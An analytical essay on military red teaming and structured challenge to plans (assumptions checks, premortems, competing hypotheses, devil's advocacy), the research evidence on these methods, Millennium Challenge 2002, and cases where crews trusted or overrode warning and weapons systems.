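The US Army had the most ambitious programme, at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, an American military outlet, the school grew out of a Pentagon team's finding that groupthink and rigid preconceptions had slowed commanders' response to insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Most accounts date the school to 2004, but the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. In May 2006, *Army pilot program graduates students* (Richmeier, 2006) reported the graduation of the first course for red team leaders, which may explain the later date.

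The full UFMCS course lasted 18 weeks and was open mainly to majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Students learned about non-Western theory, world cultures and religions, and systems of critical thinking. They also worked through case studies and spent a week on a real problem. A shorter version took two weeks, and instructors taught it at units up to seven times a year, according to UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009). The school described its curriculum as having four pillars: applied critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and reflection, and the mitigation of groupthink. Students therefore spent much of their time learning how other people see the world, on the theory that officers cannot notice their own assumptions until they meet someone who doesn't share them.

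The Army stopped funding the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million budget to other priorities. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, writes that the school had no designated successor. Special operations and cyber units still teach some red teaming, but Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports that professional education for conventional Army officers includes none. In September 2024 Oren found 235 posts for qualified red team members across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. A year later the Army removed its designated red team posts from divisions, according to The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*.

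Army doctrine still calls for red teams, although the Army has largely stopped training people to serve on them. Oren counted ten mentions of red teaming in the Army's planning manual, which has more than 400 pages, and 61 in the Marine Corps equivalent. Word counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that an officer is more likely to come across the idea in the Marine Corps manual.

The American model relies on a specialist school, which is easy to cut because it has a budget line and few defenders. The British model promotes a mindset, which is harder to abolish but also hard to measure, so a ministry could recommend it for years without knowing whether any headquarters had it. Gerber would combine the two, giving every new planner as little as two hours of training in assumption-testing and placing permanent red teams only in commands that plan continuously for major wars.

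### The port assumption, checked in full

The key assumptions check is the technique closest to ordinary planning. In the UK Ministry of Defence's version, staff highlight every assumption stated in a written plan. They then look for unstated assumptions, which often lie behind phrases such as "typically" or "experience has shown". They ask how valid each assumption is and what happens if it is wrong. The longer version, the assumptions review, adds questions such as whether an assumption was once true but no longer is, and ends with a rating of supported, caveated or unsupported.

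To be useful once the operation starts, the list of assumptions also needs to record a sign that each one is failing and the name of the person watching for it. If no one is named, staff can easily all read a warning without anyone taking responsibility for it, as happened with British planning for post-war Iraq.

A plan might assume, for example, that a port will be usable by day three. The word "usable" covers at least four separate claims, and the staff have quite different grounds for each.

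| Claim | Why the staff believe it | What would make it false | Sign to look for | What the plan loses | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channel is clear | A survey team measured it last week | Mines or a wreck since then | Divers' report, noon on day two | All use of the port | Naval liaison officer |
| The cranes work | An engineer studied photographs and puts the chance at 70% | Hidden damage or missing parts | Failed test lift on day one | Heavy loads arrive late | Engineer officer |
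| Dockers turn up | Nobody has asked them | Fighting nearby or unpaid wages | Headcount at the gate on day two | Unloading slows by half | Supply captain |
| The government admits the ships | A minister promised the ambassador | Pressure from a neighbouring state | No written clearance by day one | The port and the beach | Political adviser |

The check changes the plan. The claim about the channel looked the safest, but it drops from supported to caveated because the survey is a week old. The claim about the dockers is unsupported, and a phone call might settle it.

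The engineer's 70% covered only the cranes. Suppose the staff put the channel at 95%, the dockers at 90% and the government's permission at 95%. If the four claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 57% (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95).

A plan to use the beach greatly raises the chance of landing the force on time, to about 87%, if the beach would work 80% of the time when the port fails and the staff notice the failure soon enough. But the beach is no use if the government refuses entry, because the force would need permission to land there too. The planners had thought of the beach as insurance against the port failing, but it covers only three of the four ways that could happen.

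The signs also need deadlines. If the ships take a day to move to the beach, a failed test lift on the morning of day three comes too late to help the commander. The staff should bring the lift forward, even if that means landing an engineer with a small party ahead of everyone else.

The second column is where staff can most easily mistake rank for support. "The brigadier is confident" explains why people stopped asking whether the cranes will work, but it gives no reason to think they will. NATO comes closest to telling staff outright to judge a claim by its support and not by its source's standing, since it wants discussion to concentrate "on the issue instead of the person expressing it". The ministry also says that challenge concerns the issue and not the person, but mainly as a rule of courtesy. Its *Red Teaming Handbook* does warn about deferring to authority, whether based on rank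 or acknowledged expertise, and reprints Churchill's remark that an admiral's opinion was not more likely to be right than a captain's when the questions were entirely new.

The handbook, published at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff, includes a sensible procedure for checking sources, but it also contains factual errors. It names Jordan instead of Syria as the country that attacked Israel alongside Egypt in 1973, and it dates the attack on the World Trade Center to 9 September 2001 instead of 11 September.

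### Premortem, competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy

An assumptions check examines claims found in the plan. In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the group imagines that the plan has already failed badly and explains why. In the ministry's version, members first define the failure, then list two to six immediate causes. They trace each cause back, step by step, to a decision in the plan that somebody could still change.

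For the landing, the failure might be that the tanks are standing at the roadside without fuel. The fuel is still on a ship waiting for a crane, and the crane needs a spare part that is on the second ship because the staff loaded the stores in order of unit number. Moving one crate to the first ship would prevent this. The staff would not have found the problem by asking whether the port would be usable, since they had already discussed the port. The exercise also changes the junior officer's position, because describing a way the plan could fail is now what the colonel asked for.

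Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, helps staff decide what is going on. They draw up a table with a column for each possible explanation, choosing explanations that cannot all be true, and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

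Suppose the harbour master stops answering the radio on the eve of the landing. There may be a power cut, the government may have withdrawn its permission, or enemy raiders may hold the port. The silence fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help staff choose between them, however worrying it is. A photograph of brightly lit quays counts against a power cut, and tugs working as usual at dawn count against raiders. That leaves withdrawn permission, so the obvious next step is to call the ministry of transport.

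The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' rule, which determines how far evidence should shift the odds between two explanations. If lit quays are ten times as likely when the government has changed its mind as in a power cut, the photograph multiplies the odds of a change of mind by ten. The radio silence is equally likely under both explanations, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Counting marks in a table only approximates this calculation. Two photographs of the same lights should count as one piece of evidence, and the lights would be much less telling if the port had its own generator. The ministry partly addresses this by allowing double marks for strong evidence and having analysts ask how the ranking would change if a key item were wrong. The technique also cannot identify an explanation that nobody put in the table.

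In devil's advocacy, one person argues that an existing plan will fail and explains why. The name comes from the Catholic official who, from 1587, argued against candidates for sainthood. The ministry advises choosing someone who had little part in writing the plan, and rotating the role so that the same person isn't always the critic. It also warns that a token challenge can do harm by making planners more confident in a plan they believe has been tested. For a landing, a useful advocate would argue for the beach using tide tables and unloading rates, and would say which of those figures the commander could get checked by the next day.

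### From a question to a warning

All these techniques need a meeting, whereas graded assertion is for someone who sees an immediate danger and whose superior isn't responding. Airlines developed this kind of training after accidents in which junior crew had noticed a problem but only hinted at it. In December 1978, for instance, ten people died when a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear fault. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but never forcefully enough to make the captain land.

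A common method for challenging a senior has four steps, which the pilot and psychologist Robert Besco named probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The junior first asks a question, which lets the senior correct the mistake without losing face. If that fails, the junior states the problem and its consequence. The junior then says plainly that the present course is wrong and proposes another, and finally gives a direct warning to stop. Each step is more explicit than the last, so the senior is less likely to mistake the concern for a casual remark.

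The officer of the deck on the submarine Greeneville did not take even the first step in challenging his captain. He could have asked whether there was time for two full tracking courses. If the captain dismissed the question, he could have said that the crew had held the last course for less than half a minute and had no reliable range to the ships nearby. He could then have recommended holding the course for three minutes. If the captain still pressed on, the officer could have told him that it was unsafe to go up. The early steps carry little risk, and they give a junior officer who is under pressure, with an admiral's chief of staff looking on, an option between silence and an outburst.

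The US Army's two-challenge rule allows an aircrew member to take over from another who fails to respond to two challenges in a row. A pilot who doesn't answer may be unconscious or fixated, and the crew may have only seconds to act. A planning staff could not adopt this rule, because a commander who hears an objection and rejects it has still responded.

The ladder still works when its steps are spread over several days. At mission analysis, the supply captain asks what the plan relies on for the cranes. The next day, the captain tells the chief planner that the engineer's estimate is only 70% and that the tanks will run dry if the port opens a day late. Before the decision briefing, the captain recommends a beach plan. If there still isn't one at the briefing, the captain says that the force may stall and asks the commander to accept that risk explicitly. This goes further than *Reasonable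 Challenge*, which recommends a gentle, probing approach but gives no next step for an official whose question goes unanswered.

### What commanders have to do

A captain can go through all four steps and still achieve nothing if the commander has made up their mind. The simplest remedy in the ministry's handbook is a rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, with the most senior people last. Members may pass and speak later, and the chair varies the order among the juniors so that the same one doesn't always go first. The ministry points out that junior members are often better informed about the subject. It also suggests holding anonymous votes after brainstorming and keeping leaders out of some sessions.

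Speaking last is difficult for commanders because the staff cannot start without knowing the aim, the limits and how much risk is acceptable. Commanders can give this guidance early and still keep back their preference among the ways of achieving the aim. For example, "I need fuel at the crossroads by day five" gives the staff an aim, while "I assume we're using the port" reveals a preference. Questions can reveal a preference just as easily, if the commander asks six about the beach's defects and none about the port's.

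Commanders can also ask for the opposing case, and they get a better one if they ask early. An officer told to criticise the port plan on the morning of the briefing will produce a few general worries, but with two days, access to the survey data and an hour with the engineer, the same officer might produce a workable alternative. When a red team prepares the opposing case, the ministry expects the team's sponsor to set the question, give the team the authority it needs and be ready to act on its findings.

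Under the ministry's guide, a person who is challenged should let the challenger finish, give credit for a different view and not demand a ready-made solution. The last point is especially important in a headquarters, where officers learn to bring answers instead of problems. The supply captain may know that the cranes are unreliable but not know how to land a tank on a beach.

A commander who rejects a challenge should explain why, with evidence where necessary, and must never sideline the challenger, then or later. A good answer about the port might be that the beach floods at high tide, the divers report at noon on day two, and the ships will divert if the channel is blocked. This tells the captain what the commander has considered and what news would make the commander reconsider. By contrast, when a lieutenant colonel called a warning from an analyst in Israel's Unit 8200 imaginary,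 the analyst learned only that he didn't believe it.

*The good operation* also tells officials to record key decisions and the reasons for them where others can find them later. Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, explains what happens without such a record. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but were not ordered to develop them or required to show them to decision-makers. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

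Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear a red team's findings and planners to write down why they set any aside. A similar rule, revised in 2015, already requires US intelligence analysts to identify their core assumptions and explain why they rejected credible alternatives. For the port, a few lines would be enough to record the captain's objection, the commander's reasons, the name of the officer receiving the divers' report and the result that would change the plan.

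Recording objections in writing has drawbacks. Some officers will write them mainly to protect themselves at a later inquiry, and some commanders will become guarded once they know a clerk is taking notes. But war plans can stay on file long after the officers who wrote them have moved on, and a successor who finds a recorded objection can at least ask whether anyone tested the assumption it challenged.

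## Does organised challenge lead to better decisions?

Organised challenge can work in three ways, and its supporters often treat evidence for one as evidence for all. It may get people to raise more objections. It may make their judgements better calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Or it may produce better results in the field, such as tanks arriving with enough fuel. A staff that raises twenty objections to using a port instead of five has only increased the number of objections, and if the port was the right choice and the extra objections put the commander off it, they have done harm. Most experiments count objections or have judges rate a plan on paper. Fewer compare people's judgements with a right answer, and very few track a plan through to its execution.

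### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Much of the older research compares devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticised. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear, although Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised past research as favouring both. The participants were often business students working on a written case, and "better" often meant that judges gave their recommendations higher marks.

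One of these experiments supports the worry that challenge reduces trust in a commander. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups of business students use devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus discussion. Both forms of organised conflict produced better recommendations than consensus discussion did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to go on working together. An army needs people to carry out decisions they argued against, so it should take these drawbacks seriously.

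The resentment may fade with practice. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a similar comparison, run over time with fast-rising middle managers. The groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy again did better than the consensus groups, and with experience the managers liked the methods more and needed less time. A commander who holds one such debate a year would cause resentment without giving staff enough practice to reduce it. However, none of the groups in these experiments had a commander, so the results show how much members liked their group, not how much they trusted a superior. Some loss of trust may even be healthy, given that the crew of the submarine Greeneville trusted their captain so completely that nobody questioned him.

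Challenge also takes time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish their plans. Schweiger's students had shown the opposite pattern on assumptions, so the quality of assumptions gives little reason to prefer either method. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A two-hour session with a 10% chance of catching a fault that would hold up a landing for two days saves an average of 4.8 hours of delay (0.1 × 48). A headquarters under attack may not have two hours to spare, and in that case the time needed is a valid objection to challenge.

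The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic can replace a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment of this kind. Each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two shared the participant's preference for a low award, and the third either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

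Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, so the exercise had strengthened the position it was supposed to test. In a later experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions groups produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

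Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, since Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere dissenter. Nemeth's result suggests that giving a critic an official role may weaken the argument, even when everyone knows that the critic believes it. This is a possible drawback for a headquarters that gives the role to a supply captain who already doubts the port, although doing so would protect the captain's career.

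The evidence on whether disagreement leads to correct decisions, and not just to more solutions, comes from experiments with small groups. Each member holds only some of the facts, so the best option looks poor to everyone at first. Groups whose members disagree at the start find the best option more often than groups that agree, even when nobody initially favoured it, because disagreement keeps them talking long enough to bring out the missing facts. A planning staff is in much the same position. For example, one section may know about the cranes and another about the tides.

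### Imagining that the plan has failed

The finding first used to support the premortem has since been overstated. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Gary Klein's 2007 article on the method described this as a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

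Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. If a plan has a 60% chance of success, a staff whose estimate drops from 60% to 40% has become less accurate and may abandon a sound plan. The study could not show whether the students became more accurate, because their plan had no outcome to compare with their confidence. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions, although nobody had tested those solutions.

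The most relevant trial for military staffs used 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put them into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics marked the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and they proposed more useful changes. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had upset the real project behind the scenario, a partial check against events that most other trials lack. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation from this research, reports that the premortem did better than brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

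Only one of these experiments measured how well people carried out their plans. Fifty-two US Army cadets worked in teams on six short field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military check of the plan for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or act. This is encouraging evidence that premortems can improve results without causing delay, but it may not apply to a headquarters. A cadet team plans for minutes, knows everyone involved and sees at once whether the plan has worked, while a headquarters may wait months for an outcome and may never learn whether its plan worked.

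Teams do not always fix the problems they identify. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through the early part of a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned overly complicated designs, yet few teams simplified theirs.

The Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, has longer experience with premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of use there and concluded that the method brought out risks far more efficiently. The premortems covered real projects with money at stake, but EFCOG already regarded the method as good practice, and its review again used the number of risks listed as a proxy for project success.

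### Testing analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses has had the most demanding test, because the researchers knew the right answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the technique or to work however they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

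The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the technique chose it (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Because the groups were small, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about 27 points either way, so the technique could still help or harm substantially. But the result does not support intelligence agencies' confidence in recommending it.

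The technique did poorly partly because it has no step for considering base rates, which in this puzzle were each tribe's share of the population. Only three of its users took them into account, compared with 13 in the other group. An analyst who combined all twelve features perfectly but ignored the population figures would have wrongly chosen the Acanda, who fit the features slightly better than the Conda but make up only 5% of the population, against 30%. A military analyst faces the same problem when a report fits a rare enemy manoeuvre slightly better than a common one.

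Another weakness of the technique is its rule of ranking explanations only by the evidence against them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose four items of evidence strongly support one explanation and one strongly contradicts it, while a second explanation has one item weakly in its favour, one weakly against it and three that are neutral. The technique ranks the second explanation higher. Only five of the 25 analysts followed the rule, so most seem to have sensed the problem.

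The training changed how users worked, but they were right no more often than the other group. They were more likely to consider all the evidence, and 15 of them tested how far their conclusion depended on particular items, compared with one in the other group. They were also much better at judging which features were informative. An inspector looking for signs of careful analysis would have judged their work favourably.

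Mandel and colleagues reduced error by adjusting and averaging the analysts' estimates. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% among users of the technique and 154% among the others. Adjusting each analyst's figures to the nearest set that added up correctly cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came with groups of only two or three. Much of that gain came from random errors cancelling out, since averaging random numbers helped about as much. But averaging the analysts' figures also improved their ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not. A headquarters could copy the averaging by having three officers write down their estimates separately before anyone speaks.

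Defenders of the technique can fairly object that the puzzle supplied all four explanations, when much of the technique's purpose is to make analysts think of explanations they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that does not help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This reply is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about searching for explanations, which their experiment did not test.

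### Aircrew and the arithmetic of rare accidents

Airlines and air forces have the longest record of training people to challenge a superior. Crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and speak up, is now standard in both. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, though the change in behaviour was often observed in a simulator. They could not establish whether the training made flying safer. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a smaller effect on knowledge, but they also had little data on accidents.

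The main obstacle to proving that the training prevents accidents is that accidents are rare. If a fleet has one serious accident per 100,000 flying hours and training halves the rate, researchers would need roughly 4.5 million hours with the training and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Over that many hours, aircraft, engines and air traffic control would also change. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence against the training, and because silence in cockpits has killed people, a change in cockpit behaviour is worth having. The case is harder to extend to a planning staff, because a captain can check a co-pilot's warning about fuel against a gauge, while planners have no instrument that shows whether an ally will open its ports.

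### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even a successful challenge can become a ritual used to justify the original plan. In July and August 2002 the US military tested a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations, which relied on superior information and speed to defeat an enemy quickly. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the test was the largest joint experiment the country had ever held, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and both live and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the opposing force. General Buck Kernan, who oversaw the exercise, publicly promised "free play" in which Van Riper had a chance to win, according to The Spokesman-Review.

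The American side, called Blue, issued an ultimatum and moved its ships. Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack, so he struck first. Red defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, partly with attacks launched from commercial ships, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Blue's own side had warned it in an assessment dated 15 July that Red's training looked like practice for hitting a major American ship with many missiles at once.

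Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret until 2024. It describes how the exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They had started from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had put the losses much higher. When he later learned that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles, which reduced the losses by one cruiser.

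Restoring the ships was defensible, because thousands of real troops were due to practise landings and parachute drops on fixed dates, and the command was also testing headquarters procedures and 20 smaller initiatives. The later interventions are harder to defend. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent guidance straight to Red's chief of staff. Controllers made Red switch on its air defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the commander whom Van Riper was playing, so the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue killed him on 9 August.

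Van Riper had an obvious interest in showing that he had been unfairly denied a victory. But he rated the effect of each restriction separately and called several of them minor, and U.S. Joint Forces Command conceded the main point in its own report, which says the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". People still disagree about the exercise's value. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) calls it corrupted, while *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), written by an analyst at the command that ran it, is subtitled "Setting the Mark". After 29 July, the exercise could still show whether officers were able to run a new kind of headquarters, but not whether the concept would beat an enemy free to make its own decisions.

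*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* quotes the command's analysis plan, which was flawed before any missile was fired. The plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not include rejecting it. The best answer to the objection that challenge is only a ritual is therefore to write down, before anyone knows who will win, what result would make the commander drop the plan. Controllers can then refloat the fleet for the sake of the training without also cancelling the result.

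### Failures that nobody sees

Red teams are difficult to evaluate because their successes are hard to see. If a red team persuades a commander to land over the beach instead of through the port, and the landing goes well, nobody learns how the port plan would have gone. If the port turns out to be open on day three, the red team seems to have caused needless trouble, even if the 30% risk it identified was real. Warnings that commanders ignored are much easier to find, such as the US Central Command red team's doubts about the Afghan army. Such cases make red teams look wise but powerless, because few people count the ignored warnings that proved wrong.

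Comparing plans that had a red team with plans that did not would also be misleading. Careful commanders may be more likely to ask for a red team, which would make red teams look more effective than they are. Commanders whose plans are already in trouble may also be more likely to ask for one, which would have the opposite effect.

Practitioners sometimes have good reasons for keeping no records. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the technique for national security plans. Miller, who learned it from Van Riper, led a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007. He reports that every premortem taught its sponsors something new. But he and Rosenblum warn that opponents inside government may use the results to discredit a plan, that someone may leak them, and that participants may water a plan down or delay it in a futile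 attempt to remove all risk. They therefore hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". This protects candour, but outsiders have only the practitioners' word that the sessions helped.

Some predictions can be checked whatever the commander decides. For example, a headquarters can find out whether a port opened by day three even if the force used a beach instead. It could record the planners' and the red team's estimates and compare their accuracy over several years. This would measure their judgement but not whether the red team improved results, since a red team can correctly predict when a port will open and still give poor advice on what to do about it.

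Measuring whether these techniques improve results would take an experiment with officers, but trials on serving planning staffs are hard to find. Recruitment need not be an obstacle. *Challenges to Creative Thinking* reports survey experiments on decisions in a deterrence crisis with 479 serving officers at US military colleges, though it examined their background beliefs rather than ways of challenging a plan. The same number would make about 80 teams of six, half of which could use a premortem before fighting an opponent free to act as it chose. If half of the teams without a premortem won, the trial would probably detect a win rate of 80% among the premortem teams but would probably miss one of 60%.

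## What has happened when crews and commanders believed or overruled a machine?

An officer who doubts that a port will open can question the engineer who said so, but the crew of an air defence battery may have only a symbol on a screen as evidence that an approaching object is an enemy missile. They can accept or reject the symbol, and it can be right or wrong. Cases from 1983 to 2003 include an example of each of the four combinations.

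| | People followed the machine | People overrode the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Patriot crews, Iraq, 2003: engaged nine Iraqi missiles, none of which did any damage | USS Vincennes, Persian Gulf, 1988: shot down an airliner, killing 290 people |
| Machine wrong | Patriot crews, Iraq, 2003: shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people | Stanislav Petrov, Soviet Union, 1983: rejected a false warning of nuclear attack |

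An officer might learn to distrust machines from Petrov's case alone, or to trust them from the Vincennes alone. It is more useful to compare what people could see besides the machine's answer, how long they had to decide, and how certain that answer appeared.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command post for Oko, the satellite system that watched for American missile launches. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, Soviet forces had shot down an airliner on its way to Seoul three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. Oko reported one launch from the United States, then four more, and gave its warning the highest reliability rating.

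Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He could not launch anything himself. He had only minutes to decide, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the warning on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Specialists watching the satellite's optical images saw no missile. Ground radars did not detect one either, though they could not have done so in the first few minutes.

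Petrov's most valuable reason for doubting the alarm was that a real attack would probably involve more than five missiles, because this reasoning did not come from the satellite. A reliability rating calculated from the satellite's own signal could not show that the signal was sunlight. But the argument was not conclusive, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy Soviet command posts. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50. His judgement was reasonable, but he was also lucky. Most of the detail in this account depends on his memory.

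### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles, killing everyone aboard the airliner.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. One operator had also reported a military code. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

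Aegis supplied the airliner's altitude, speed and code, from which a calm crew could have worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner, but it did not identify it as one. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so his officers had to read it from smaller screens and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that Aegis "correctly identified" the airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

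The Vincennes therefore fits its place in the table only loosely. Several of the crew thought they were reporting what the machine showed, so the crew did not knowingly overrule it. Telling them to trust Aegis would not have helped. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the Vincennes as one of four case studies, argues that software choices made by procurement officials and contractors added to the risk of accidents, but it does not deny that people also made mistakes.

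Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat. During that time an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had already concluded that the aircraft was not a threat. The officer's doubt was right, but Rogers heard it during a gun battle and amid repeated reports that the aircraft was descending. He also had reason to fear waiting, because in May 1987 another American frigate, the Stark, had held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew.

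### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American air defence system that can track, classify and shoot down missiles largely automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The object was a British Tornado aircraft returning to base. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

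The computer classified objects by flight path and other features, and its criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The crew also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler type of query. The computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for calling something a missile, so the missing reply gave the crew no separate reason to believe the symbol, even though it looked like confirmation.

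The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

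US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated and found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises its conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This makes the case more worrying, because it means a crew could follow its Army training and still kill two allies.

Less than two weeks later, the Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The military's investigation faulted operators at two Patriot batteries, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Central Command took more than 20 months to release the investigation.

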